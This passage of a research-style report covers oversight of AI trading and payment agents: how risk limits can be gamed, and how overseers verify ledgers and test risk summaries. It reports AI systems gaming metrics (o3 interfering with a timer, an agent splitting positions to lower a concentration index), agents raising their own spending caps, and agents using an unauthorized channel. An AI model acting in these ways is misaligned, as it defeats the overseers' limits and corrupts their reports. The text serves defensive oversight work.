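- the trader can buy or sell any payoff, in any quantity, at a fixed price;
- the price of protection rises without limit relative to its probability;
- the limit applies only to the result at the end of the period.

In the standard Black-Scholes model of option prices, the condition on the price of protection holds whenever a share's expected return differs from the interest rate. Real markets meet the conditions less well; for example, a broker would not let an account with $100,000 promise to pay $6 million without more collateral.

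An agent that can only buy and sell assets outright cannot create these payoffs, because it can never lose more than it holds. The result is more worrying for agents that can sell uncovered options, like many in Wang and Saxena's audit. For them, a cap on the worst reachable loss protects more directly than a stricter ES limit. A cap of $100,000 would rule out the last two rows of the table, whatever their probabilities.

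### Why a larger position can pass the same limit

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) traces the problem to positive homogeneity, which means that doubling every holding exactly doubles the measured risk. Suppose a portfolio costs nothing, has an ES of zero or less and has some chance of a gain. Making it a thousand times larger multiplies its possible gains and losses by a thousand, but it still costs nothing and its ES is still zero or less. The trader can add this larger portfolio to existing holdings without raising the total ES, because the ES of a combination is never greater than the sum of the ES of its parts.

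The same argument applies to every coherent risk measure. Armstrong and Brigo prove that a limit based on one fails to restrain a trader with limited liability if and only if such a portfolio exists. Their result requires a market in which prices do not depend on the size of an order.

Ignoring interest, if the trader can buy or sell any payoff, the portfolio exists when a contract that pays a fixed sum if some event happens costs at least 1/p times its expected payout, where p is the share of worst cases that the ES averages. The contract would have to cost at least 100 times its expected payout for a 99% ES, and at least 40 times for the 97.5% ES in the Basel rules.

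If the trader can buy only assets with normally distributed returns, the portfolio is very unlikely to exist. Its expected return would have to exceed the interest rate by at least 2.67 standard deviations, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less. An ES limit should therefore work reasonably well for an agent that holds ordinary shares.

The result was different for options on the S&P 500. The researchers used actual buying and selling prices from five days in February 2014 to search for a portfolio with no cost and a negative ES. They used two probability models for the index, one based on past returns and the other fitted to option prices. Under both models, such a portfolio existed on all five days, even when ES covered only the worst 0.4% of cases.

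The search assumed that traders could buy any quantity at the quoted prices, so it does not show that anyone could have made unlimited money. The lowest level at which a portfolio existed also varied with the model, and even between two runs of the same simulation. Some of these portfolios may only have exploited errors in the models. Such errors still matter to an overseer, because an agent that looks for the most profitable trades under an ES limit will tend to find the trades whose risk the model underestimates most.

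### Making risk grow faster than size

Armstrong and Brigo recommend convex risk measures, which can grow faster than the size of a position. They also show that a limit on expected utility works if the overseer's utility function gives losses increasing weight as they grow. In a market with a finite number of assets and fixed prices, such a limit fails only if there is a true arbitrage, a chance of profit with no cost and no possibility of loss.

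The risk measure in Chen's loss budget already behaves this way. When γ is 0.005, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has a measured risk of $181, and a 1% chance of losing $2,000 has a measured risk of about $1,080. Doubling the position makes the measured risk about six times as large, so the agent cannot keep enlarging a trade within a fixed budget.

This gives the agent a new reason to split a position. If it divides the $2,000 position equally between two accounts with separate budgets, each account is charged $181. The total is $362 instead of $1,080, although both accounts would lose money in the same event. Artzner and colleagues gave a similar reason for wanting subadditivity, which is that a firm might otherwise break itself up to reduce its capital requirement.

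Armstrong and Brigo find this argument less persuasive since the financial crisis and think regulators should apply stricter limits to larger institutions. Breaking up a bank is slow and expensive, but opening another account for an agent can take minutes. An overseer who adopts a convex measure therefore has to combine all accounts under common control before calculating it.

### Limits that apply throughout the period

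The theorems so far concern limits on the final result, but banks usually check traders' positions at least once a day. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a limit that applies at every moment. The risk manager estimates the possible loss over a short window, assuming the trader's position stays the same.

This can restrain even a trader who is indifferent to very large losses, provided the trader can only buy and sell the asset itself. To reproduce the dangerous payoffs in this way, the trader would sometimes need an enormous position, which the limit forbids. With an interest rate of zero, a 99% ES limit is effective if and only if:

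|μ| / σ < 2.67 / √Δ

Here μ is the asset's expected annual return, σ is its annual standard deviation and Δ is the length of the window in years. The asset in the paper's numerical examples has an expected return of 15% and a standard deviation of 25%, so the left side is 0.6. The right side is 2.67 for a one-year window and about 42 for a window of one trading day. Ordinary assets should easily satisfy the condition if the window is short.

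This condition does not depend on the size of the limit, but the size determines how large a position the trader can hold. An effective limit is equivalent to a cap on the position. For the asset in the paper, a one-day ES limit of $5,000 allows a holding of about $120,000. The overseer could set that cap directly, which is easier to check, but would then have to lower it whenever the asset became more volatile.

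A limit can be effective in this technical sense and still be too loose. In one of the paper's examples, a small ES limit benefited a cautious manager because the trader then took a modest amount of worthwhile risk. But once the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have preferred no trading.

The protection disappears if the trader can also trade derivatives, such as options. The trader can choose a derivative that comfortably meets the ES limit and, if the market moves against it, exchange it for another that also meets the limit. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, in the Black-Scholes model, the trader can still reach almost any utility by repeating this. They suggest that limits on expected utility or stress tests may work better for derivatives.

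An overseer who relies on frequent checks therefore also needs to control which products the agent can trade.

### Why a good record does not settle the matter

Giving larger limits only to agents that have earned them might not avoid these problems, because the option seller in the last section could easily qualify. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that anyone who pays managers according to results faces the same problem.

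A manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one by taking fair bets. Suppose a skilled manager reliably earns 10% a year. An unskilled manager can take a bet that turns $100 into $110 with probability 10/11 and otherwise loses everything. The expected result is $100, so the bet should be available in any market with reasonable prices. After five years, about 62% of the managers who take this bet every year will have the same record as the skilled one.

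In an earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) use this kind of imitation to show that managers without skill can exploit any fee structure that does not penalize poor results. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses reduces the problem but does not remove it, because many imitators will not have had their large loss by then. Even with penalties, they find, imitators can capture a substantial part of the fees meant for skilled managers. They conclude that no payment scheme can separate the two groups using only past returns.

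According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, pay reforms need to come with transparency about positions and strategies. Transparency suits AI agents well, because an overseer with a complete ledger can see that an agent sells options, whatever its returns have been. A principal who chooses between agents by their advertised returns can't see this, and should ask for the holdings.

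### Would an AI agent do this without being told to?

Armstrong and Brigo's argument can apply to AI agents, even though they do not collect bonuses or worry about losing their jobs, because it only requires an objective that fails to count very large losses in full. Developers could create such an objective by accident. For example, they might train a trading agent in a simulation that restarts when the account's $100,000 is gone. A trade that would have lost $6 million then counts the same as one that lost $100,000, so the agent has the incentives of a trader with limited liability.

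Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a firm tests 50 careful agents that each earn $200 a day and 50 that sell options, like the one in the last section, and then keeps the 20 with the highest profits. After 20 trading days, about 45 of the option sellers will not yet have had a large loss, and all of them will rank above every careful agent. The firm will therefore keep only option sellers, the agents with the most hidden risk, even though no agent tried to get around a limit.

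METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the way it was scored in some programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, the model sometimes interfered with the timer instead, without being told to. The tasks had no limit on VaR or concentration, so they show that a model can exploit its scoring but not how often a trading agent would.

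Chen's tests are more relevant. Chen designed the successful attacks on the loss budget, so they don't show that models look for such weaknesses. But the models tended to try again after a refusal, which could lead them to a weakness by accident.

An overseer can respond without knowing whether an agent meant to exploit a limit. In training and testing, the full loss should count, even when it exceeds the money in the account. The overseer can also track a second measure that does not affect the agent's limits or ranking. When the agent split asset A into four entries, the HHI fell by 43%, but the loss from a failure of A stayed at $40,000. If the measure used as a limit improves sharply and the second measure does not change, someone should check the ledger before raising the agent's limit.

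## How can an overseer check a number someone else computed?

Suppose a vendor runs the agent with the five-asset ledger and reports an HHI of 0.28. The figure could be wrong for three different reasons:

- The calculation is wrong, as when JPMorgan's spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of an average.
- A record is false. The agent never bought asset B and still has that $30,000 in asset A, so the true index is 0.52.
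- A record is missing. The agent holds another $50,000 of asset A in an account outside the ledger, so the true index is 0.41.

An overseer can use mathematics to check almost completely whether a number was calculated correctly from the records. Mathematics helps much less with false or missing records, because a formula uses only the records put into it.

### Repeating the calculation

The simplest check is to get the records and recalculate the index. This requires a log that the vendor can add to but cannot secretly edit. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different hash. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash. An overseer who kept yesterday's last hash can tell whether anyone has rewritten the earlier entries, but not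 whether those entries were true to begin with.

Chen's loss-budget system keeps an append-only log of this general kind. The log records each action's class, the amount reserved, the decision, the budget before and after, and hashes of the action and its result. A separate log holds the model's raw output, which the operator may delete or redact. This saves storage and protects privacy, but it may leave an overseer without the agent's explanation for what it proposed.

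Estimates of loss are harder to repeat than an HHI, because they may depend on random numbers or the time of day. Chen therefore requires deterministic replay, in which the same inputs always produce the same output. The software derives its random numbers from the action, the state of the database and the version of the risk model. It also sorts records in a fixed order, rounds decimals to six places and never reads the system clock. Replay starts from the agent's recorded proposals, so the language model doesn't have to be repeatable. The contract specifies the version of the risk model, so if a vendor quietly switched to a more lenient one, the replay would not match the vendor's results.

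Chen had tested the parts of this design separately but had not yet run the full replay test. Even a perfect replay would repeat any mistake in the estimates.

### Checking a ledger too large to keep

A platform whose agents pay millions of merchants may not want to give every overseer a full copy of its ledger. The HHI suits this situation unusually well. It is the sum of the squared amounts, which computer scientists call the second frequency moment, divided by the square of the total. The total needs only one running sum. *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments* (Alon, Matias and Szegedy, 1996) shows how to estimate the sum of squares with far less memory than it would take to keep a separate sum for every merchant.

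Their method gives each item a random plus or minus sign and keeps one running total of the signed amounts. The square of that total estimates the sum of the squared amounts. In the five-asset ledger, in thousands of dollars, the signs +, −, +, +, − give 40 − 30 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 20, for an estimate of 400. The signs +, +, −, +, − give 60, for an estimate of 3,600. The average estimate over all 32 possible sets of signs is 2,800, the true sum of squares. This is because the product of any two different items' signed amounts is positive as often as it is negative, so these products cancel out. Dividing 2,800 by 100², the square of the ledger's total, gives 0.28.

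A single estimate is unreliable, so the method averages estimates in groups and takes the median of the group averages. For an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives roughly 20,000 running totals. That is far too many for five assets, but the number barely grows with the number of items, so the method could save a lot of memory with millions of merchants. It is better suited to payments than to holdings, because a change in an asset's price changes the value held without any trade, and the overseer would then have to update every total.

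The overseer must keep the signs secret. An agent that knew two merchants had opposite signs could pay both the same amount, and the payments would cancel out in the total.

The largest share is harder to estimate this way than the HHI, even though it looks simpler. Alon and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the largest count to within a third unless its memory grows in proportion to the number of possible items. Their proof uses sequences in which no item appears more than twice, so the result matters little to an overseer who only wants to spot a merchant with, say, a tenth of the money.

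An overseer who wants an exact answer can make the vendor prove it. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) presents a method in which the overseer sees each record once, keeps only a few numbers, and then questions the vendor, who has the whole ledger.

Suppose an agent pays four suppliers $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. In thousands, the sum of squares is 30, and the HHI is 0.30. Give the suppliers the coordinates (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The formula f(x, y) = 4 − x − 2y then gives each supplier's amount at its coordinates. Before the first payment, the overseer secretly picks another point, say (5, 7), where f is −15.

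The overseer can work out this −15 without storing the four amounts. At the point (5, 7), the suppliers have fixed weights of 24, −30, −28 and 35, and the overseer multiplies each payment by its supplier's weight and adds the result to a running total. When the vendor claims that the sum of squares is 30, the check goes as follows:

1. The vendor adds up f² over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the resulting formula, 2x² − 12x + 20. The overseer checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 20 and 10, add up to 30.
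2. The overseer reveals the 5. The vendor's formula equals 10 at x = 5. The vendor now sends f² with x fixed at 5, which is 4y² + 4y + 1. The overseer checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to 10.
3. The overseer puts the 7 into this second formula and gets 225. This is the square of −15, so the overseer accepts the claim.

To claim 26, the vendor would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so the false one would almost certainly give the wrong value at x = 5. The vendor would then need another false formula in step 2, which would almost certainly fail in step 3. The real method uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. In experiments by Cormode and colleagues, the chance of accepting a wrong answer was about 1 in 10¹⁶. Doubling the number of possible suppliers adds only one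 round of questions. Once the overseer has revealed a secret point, the next check needs a new one.

The proof covers the records the overseer saw, so the vendor must not control the stream of records. The overseer should receive it directly from an exchange or a payment gateway.

### Proving a limit without showing the holdings

A vendor might refuse to show its records because competitors could copy the agent's strategy. Hedge funds have the same concern. *Risk Assurance for Hedge Funds Using Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Szydlo, 2005) proposes a way for a fund to prove that it is within its risk limits without revealing its portfolio. A later patent, *Process for Verifiably Communicating Risk Characteristics of an Investment Portfolio* (Szydlo, 2012), describes the method in detail.

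The fund manager first makes a commitment to the quantity of each asset. A commitment is a number that reveals nothing about the quantity but that the manager cannot later open to show a different quantity. Szydlo uses this form:

C = gᵇ × hʳ

Here b is the quantity, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are public. Multiplying two commitments produces a commitment to the sum of their quantities. The investor can therefore combine commitments, weighting each by its public price, without learning the quantities.

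Suppose the contract limits asset A to half of the portfolio. Then the total minus twice the value of A must be zero or more. In the five-asset ledger, this difference is $20,000. The investor calculates a commitment to the difference, and the manager has to show that the hidden number is not negative. The manager writes the number in binary, commits to each digit, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. In this arithmetic, a negative number would appear as an enormous one and need more digits than the proof allows. The investor learns only that the fund is within the limit, which makes this a zero-knowledge proof.

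A limit on the HHI takes one more step because it involves squares. To show that the index is at most 0.30, the manager proves that:

0.30 × total² − sum of squares ≥ 0

For the ledger, this is 3,000 − 2,800 = 200, in thousands of dollars. The manager also commits to the squares and proves that they match the holdings. Szydlo describes a quadratic limit of the same type on a portfolio's variance.

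The method can also cover losses under a stated condition, such as a 20% fall in the market. The contract could list what each asset would be worth after the fall and set a minimum value for the portfolio. If the agent sells options, the overseer would learn much more from this proof than from one about the HHI.

Zero-knowledge proofs add cost and complexity, and a principal who owns the agent's account can read the ledger instead. The proofs make more sense when a vendor has to satisfy many customers or a regulator. Szydlo also describes a simpler version, in which the manager sends the commitments and states the risk figures without proof, and a third party can open the commitments later.

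In either version, the manager could commit to false quantities. The patent states that the proofs assume honest commitments. It proposes giving a third party the keys to open the commitments and compare the quantities with exchange and brokerage records. If the quantities didn't match, the signed commitments would be evidence of fraud.

Cryptocurrency exchanges face a similar problem when they try to show that they hold enough to repay their customers. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes Provisions, a system in which an exchange commits to its assets and debts and proves that the assets are at least as large as the debts. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) describes a design that lets someone prove they control a bitcoin holding above a stated size without revealing which holding it is or its exact amount.

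### Are the records true?

An overseer can check a record against a receipt from someone the agent does not control, such as a bank's confirmation, an exchange's trade record or a blockchain entry. A receipt shows that money moved, but not what an asset is now worth or whether a supplier delivered anything or will honour a refund.

Even a genuine record of ownership can mislead if the assets are borrowed. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes that cryptocurrency exchanges themselves declare which blockchain addresses are theirs, so a proof may include borrowed assets. According to *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026), exchanges have typically left long gaps between proofs, such as a month, which makes it easier for a dishonest one to borrow assets shortly before each proof. More frequent proofs would help, but existing methods rely on customers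 taking part every time, and a large exchange may have around a million balance changes in three minutes.

Checking every receipt may be too expensive if a person has to do it. A random sample is often enough to detect widespread errors. Suppose 1% of the records are false. Each check has a 99% chance of picking a true record, so the chance that n checks all miss the false ones is 0.99ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs:

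0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The auditor therefore has to check 299 records. The number is the same for ten thousand records or ten million, but it depends heavily on how common the false ones are:

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false record. If the auditor notices only half of them, the 299 rises to 598.

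Random checks can easily miss a single large false record. Suppose an agent's ledger has 10,000 payments worth $1 million in total: 9,999 genuine payments of $50 and one false payment of $500,050. The false payment makes up half of the total, but checking 299 payments at random has only a 3% chance of finding it. The auditor could instead pick dollars at random and check the payment that each dollar belongs to. Each pick would have about a 50% chance of finding the false payment, and ten picks would find it 99.9% of the time. Checking every payment above a certain size would also work.

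Neither method catches a large payment that the ledger records as a small one. If the agent paid $500,000 and the ledger says $50, the auditor will rarely pick that entry. So the auditor should also start from the bank's records and look for each payment in the ledger. It is safest to check every action that has no price, such as deleting a database.

The vendor should hand over the log's latest hash before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise, the vendor could correct the chosen records before the auditor sees them.

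### Are the records complete?

If an agent has a second account that never appears in the ledger, every hash, proof and sampled entry is the same as it would be without that account. The overseer therefore cannot detect the account by checking the ledger alone, however good the cryptography is, and needs information from another source.

An exchange proving its solvency has an incentive to leave out some of what it owes, but each customer knows their own balance and can check that the total includes it. This check usually relies on a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the balances into one hash and lets customers check their own balances without seeing anyone else's. *LPOR* (2026) argues that this method is too cumbersome for ordinary users. It proposes a public list of balances that users can add up themselves, while auditors verify that the list matches the exchange's commitment.

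A customer who colludes with the exchange can defeat this check. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* describes an attack in which a customer agrees to let the exchange leave out their balance. The exchange still owes the money, but nobody complains, and it appears solvent to the other customers. According to the paper, the colluding customer takes no risk.

A firm could ask its suppliers to confirm that the agent's ledger includes their payments, but a supplier colluding with the vendor would not report an omission. A stronger check is to compare balances. The opening balance plus all deposits, minus all withdrawals, should equal the closing balance that the exchange or bank reports, after allowing for gains and losses. If the principal is the agent's only source of money and the agent cannot borrow, a hidden portfolio would make the two figures differ.

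Borrowing and derivatives weaken this check, because a small deposit can support a large exposure, as it did at Archegos. The check also misses actions that cost no money, such as copying customer data or gaining an administrator role. To detect those, the overseer would need logs from the systems where they could have happened.

Limiting what an agent can do is generally easier than searching for hidden activity afterwards. In Chen's design, the agent has no passwords for databases or payment services. It can only make proposals to a gateway, which writes the log and carries out the actions it approves. Chen does not claim that it protects against stolen credentials, a compromised gateway or hidden channels. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had communicated through an unauthorized channel. The limits also need protection, since researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found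 that agents could raise their own spending caps.

### Complete records that still hide a concentration

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows that an overseer may be unable to find a concentration of bad assets even if the calculation is right and every record is true, complete and public.

In the paper's example, a seller has many classes of loans. One class might be mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in a few classes always default, and the others default half the time. Only the seller knows which classes are bad. The seller packages the loans into thousands of products, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

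Bad loans do little harm if the seller mixes all the loans at random, but the seller can instead put extra bad loans into some products. Suppose a product contains 400 ordinary loans and pays nothing if more than 220 of them default. On average, 200 will default, and the chance of more than 220 is roughly 2%. Replacing 20 of the loans with bad ones raises this chance to roughly 15%.

A buyer can see which loans are in each product, but does not know which pattern to look for. With 1,000 classes of loans, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 that might be the bad ones. A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every set and see whether any is overrepresented in some group of products. Real buyers need a faster method, but the problem is equivalent to finding an unusually dense cluster in a large random network, and computer scientists believe no fast method can do that when the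 cluster is small enough. Arora and colleagues assume this is true, since nobody has proved it. In some versions of their model, buyers cannot prove that the seller cheated even after the losses occur.

The result concerns large markets and sellers with private information, so it doesn't justify distrusting an HHI for five ordinary assets. It also matters less for products whose payments shrink gradually as loans default than for those that pay all or nothing. But an agent could buy 1,000 of the all-or-nothing products in equal amounts and report an HHI of 0.001. Listing the loans inside each product, as the Basel rules require of banks that invest in funds, would not reveal the problem either, though an overseer who learned which classes were bad could find it by counting.

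Arora and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, products can be designed so that a seller cannot rig them this way. An overseer dealing with existing products could treat everything from one seller as a single holding. All 1,000 products would then count towards the same limit, and the overseer would not have to find the bad loans.

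## How would one test whether a summary is useful?

Even a correct calculation from true and complete records may not help an overseer. Four tests would show whether it does:

- Prediction: do losses turn out about as large and as frequent as the number implies?
- Separation: does the number rank dangerous ledgers above safe ones?
- Resistance: does it still do so after an agent has searched for ways to lower it?
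- Decisions: do overseers choose better with the number than without it?

A summary can pass one test and fail another. A VaR that is always half the correct figure fails the prediction test but still ranks all ledgers in the correct order. The HHI does not forecast an amount of money, so an overseer cannot check it directly against losses, but the other three tests still apply.

### Counting the days worse than VaR

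Backtesting compares past forecasts with what happened next. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on about 1% of days, or 2.5 days in a trading year of 250. The Basel Committee sorts banks into three zones by the actual count. Under the older VaR-based rules, the zone also determined the multiplier for the bank's capital:

| Days worse than VaR, out of 250 | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the VaR is correct |
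|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% |

The zones detect large errors but often miss moderate ones. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, the bank still has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone.

The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test in 1995. If losses exceed the VaR on x of n days, the test compares how well the observed rate x/n and the promised rate p explain the record:

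LR = 2 ln[((x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n−x)) / (p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x))]

The test rejects the VaR at the 5% significance level if the result is above 3.84. For a 99% VaR over 250 days, six days with losses above the VaR give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects the VaR at seven or more. It also rejects a count of zero, because the VaR is then probably too high. If losses exceeded the VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, it would still pass about 76% of the time.

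Neither method accounts for when the bad days occur. Five bad days in one week count the same as five spread over a year, even though the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly to a changing market.

Agents also change more often than once a year. If a developer replaced the agent's model 60 days ago, there is a 55% chance that losses have not exceeded a correct 99% VaR on any day since then. If losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should, the chance is still 30%. Sixty days without such a loss is therefore only weak evidence that the VaR is correct. Losses would exceed a 95% VaR on more days, which gives more data, but that tests a less extreme part of the distribution.

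A risk number can also pass a backtest and still miss the main danger. The agent described earlier, which sells options every day, would land in the green zone in about 99% of years. Its VaR would be accurate, but the firm could still lose $150,000 in a day.

### Scoring forecasts of expected shortfall

An overseer choosing between two vendors' forecasts needs a score that favours the more accurate one. Kou and Peng call a risk measure elicitable if such a score exists, that is, if there is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is correct.

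VaR is elicitable. For a 95% VaR, the penalty is 5 cents for every dollar by which the forecast exceeds the loss, and 95 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast. In the earlier example with 100 days of price changes, the five largest losses were $9,000, $5,000, $4,000, $3,500 and $3,500, and the 95% VaR was $3,000. Forecasting $5,000 every day instead of $3,000 would reduce the penalties on those five days by $5,500 but add $9,500 on the other 95, so the correct forecast has a total penalty $4,000 lower.

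Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such penalty exists for ES alone. A small example shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a firm gets a loan with a 4% chance of losing $100 or a contract that always loses $80. The loan and the contract each have a 95% ES of $80. With the coin toss, the worst 5% of cases consist of 2% in which the firm loses $100 and 3% in which it loses $80, so the ES is $88. But the expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of the penalties for the loan and the contract. If $80 gave the lowest expected penalty for each of them, it would also give the lowest for the coin toss, even though the correct ES is $88.

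Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, replied that elicitability matters for comparing forecasts, not for checking whether one forecast is acceptable. One of their tests adds up the losses on days worse than VaR. If the ES forecast stays the same throughout, the formula is:

Z = 1 − (sum of those losses) / (n × (1 − α) × ES)

Z averages zero when the forecast is right and is negative when losses are larger than expected. With a 97.5% ES of $5,000, the losses over 250 days should add up to about $31,250. If they add up to $50,000, Z is −0.6. For typical loss distributions, the test rejects the forecast at the 5% level only when Z falls to about −0.7, so the forecast would pass even with losses 60% above expectation.

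Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. For a VaR forecast v, a positive ES forecast e and an actual loss x, one suitable penalty is:

penalty = [v + max(0, x − v) / (1 − α)] / e + ln e

The part in square brackets has its lowest average when v is the correct VaR, and that minimum is the ES. The expected penalty is then ES/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals the ES. An overseer who receives both numbers from each vendor can therefore compare the vendors fairly.

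These replies answer most of the theoretical objection to ES, but a 97.5% ES still depends on about six days of data a year.

### Failures too rare to count

For a rare failure, such as deleting the wrong database, the record may contain no examples at all. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

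Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need about 4,700 trials to show the same thing.

Trials on similar tasks with the same model are rarely independent. By the formula for equal holdings, 3,000 trials with a pairwise correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 97 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.1% to roughly 3%.

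Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate rare behaviour from fewer trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the near-miss forecast mentioned earlier. The researchers fitted a line to the ten test prompts most likely to produce a harmful response, then extended it to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set would be to produce one. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

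In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

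The method did worse on real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used it to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. An overseer should therefore not treat such a forecast as an upper limit.

Another approach is to make failures more common during the test and correct for this afterwards. Suppose an agent deletes a table once in 10,000 runs, and a deliberately altered version does so once in 10. If the original agent is 1,000 times less likely to make each deletion, each one counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 runs, the altered version would delete about 50 tables, which count as 0.05 failures, a rate of 1 in 10,000 runs.

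Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to harmful text from five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of harmful text by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one instruction may not hold for a paraphrase. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. For an agent, the tester would also need a safe copy of the database, because the altered version is designed to cause failures.

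In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They used the new model's rate of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast its rate after release. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

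But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate as the simulation. The simulation was better for 11 of 20 behaviours, but there was no evidence of an advantage on average. It helped more when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for a behaviour that later occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. The simulation also becomes less precise for very rare events, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

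None of these studies forecast financial losses, but the comparison with an unchanged rate is a good standard for a risk summary. If the summary cannot predict next month's losses better than assuming they will equal this month's, the overseer gains little from it.

### Picking out dangerous orders

Barton and colleagues tested separation on the DXAP fleet. They asked whether a program could pick out the 205 positions that ended in liquidation from 6,390 closed ones. The baseline used 25 concrete features. The alternative added a neural encoder, a small language model that read the same text as the trading agent and turned it into numbers for the prediction. Each method flagged the riskiest 10% of orders:

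| Method | Liquidations caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | About 20 | 3.2% |
| Concrete features | 57 | 8.9% |
| Neural encoder | 71 | 11.1% |

Both methods did better than chance, but the encoder still missed 134 liquidations, and about eight in nine of its flags were false alarms.

The encoder improved on the baseline only after it had read the order. It could therefore help screen orders before they reach an exchange, but it could not warn an overseer before the agent has decided what to do. The researchers call the result provisional, and the difference between the encoder's performance before and after reading the order could be due to chance. The encoder was also a different model from the ones that traded, so the result does not show that the agents detected that their orders were dangerous.

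A much simpler rule might work better. Flagging every order from trend-following agents on the highest frequency setting would have caught 128 liquidations with only slightly more flags. But the researchers identified this group from the same liquidations, so the rule needs a test on later data before anyone relies on it.

Barton and colleagues also list rules that they adopted after their own failed or retracted claims. Several apply to any test of a summary:

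- Treat each market day as one observation, because positions opened on the same day share the same market. Counting positions separately made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.
- Compare the new measure with a simple baseline. Doing so eliminated three of their apparent discoveries.
- Compare identical setups to see how much results vary by chance. Theirs differed by about $3,500.
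- Choose the analysis in advance. One of their p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back to 0.0277 as they kept checking it.

### Letting an agent search for weaknesses

A summary can mislead when an agent searches for the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 portfolios all have a true expected shortfall (ES) of $5,000, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1,000. The lowest estimate will be about $1,760 on average, or about $3,460 with only ten portfolios. The portfolio the agent picks is as risky as the others, and its estimate is low only because of error.

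A test of resistance to gaming should therefore measure risk again after the agent has chosen its portfolio, using new data or a measure the agent has not seen. The tester gives the agent the summary's formula, a profit target and a limit on reported risk, then compares the result with the portfolio the agent chooses without the limit. If the limit reduces reported expected shortfall (ES) by 40% and the new estimate by 35%, the summary still tracks risk well. If the new estimate does not fall, the agent has lowered the reported figure without reducing risk. Replaying recorded proposals, as Chen did for the Authority Frontier, cannot test this because the agent has no chance to adapt.

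*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* shows that a forecast of risk can become more accurate while the risk itself grows. The researchers told a small language model to keep a password secret, then trained it to make a forecast of its worst leak more accurate. Without safeguards, this training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method, which ignores changes that would make the forecast more accurate by raising the risk, reduced both the error and the risk.

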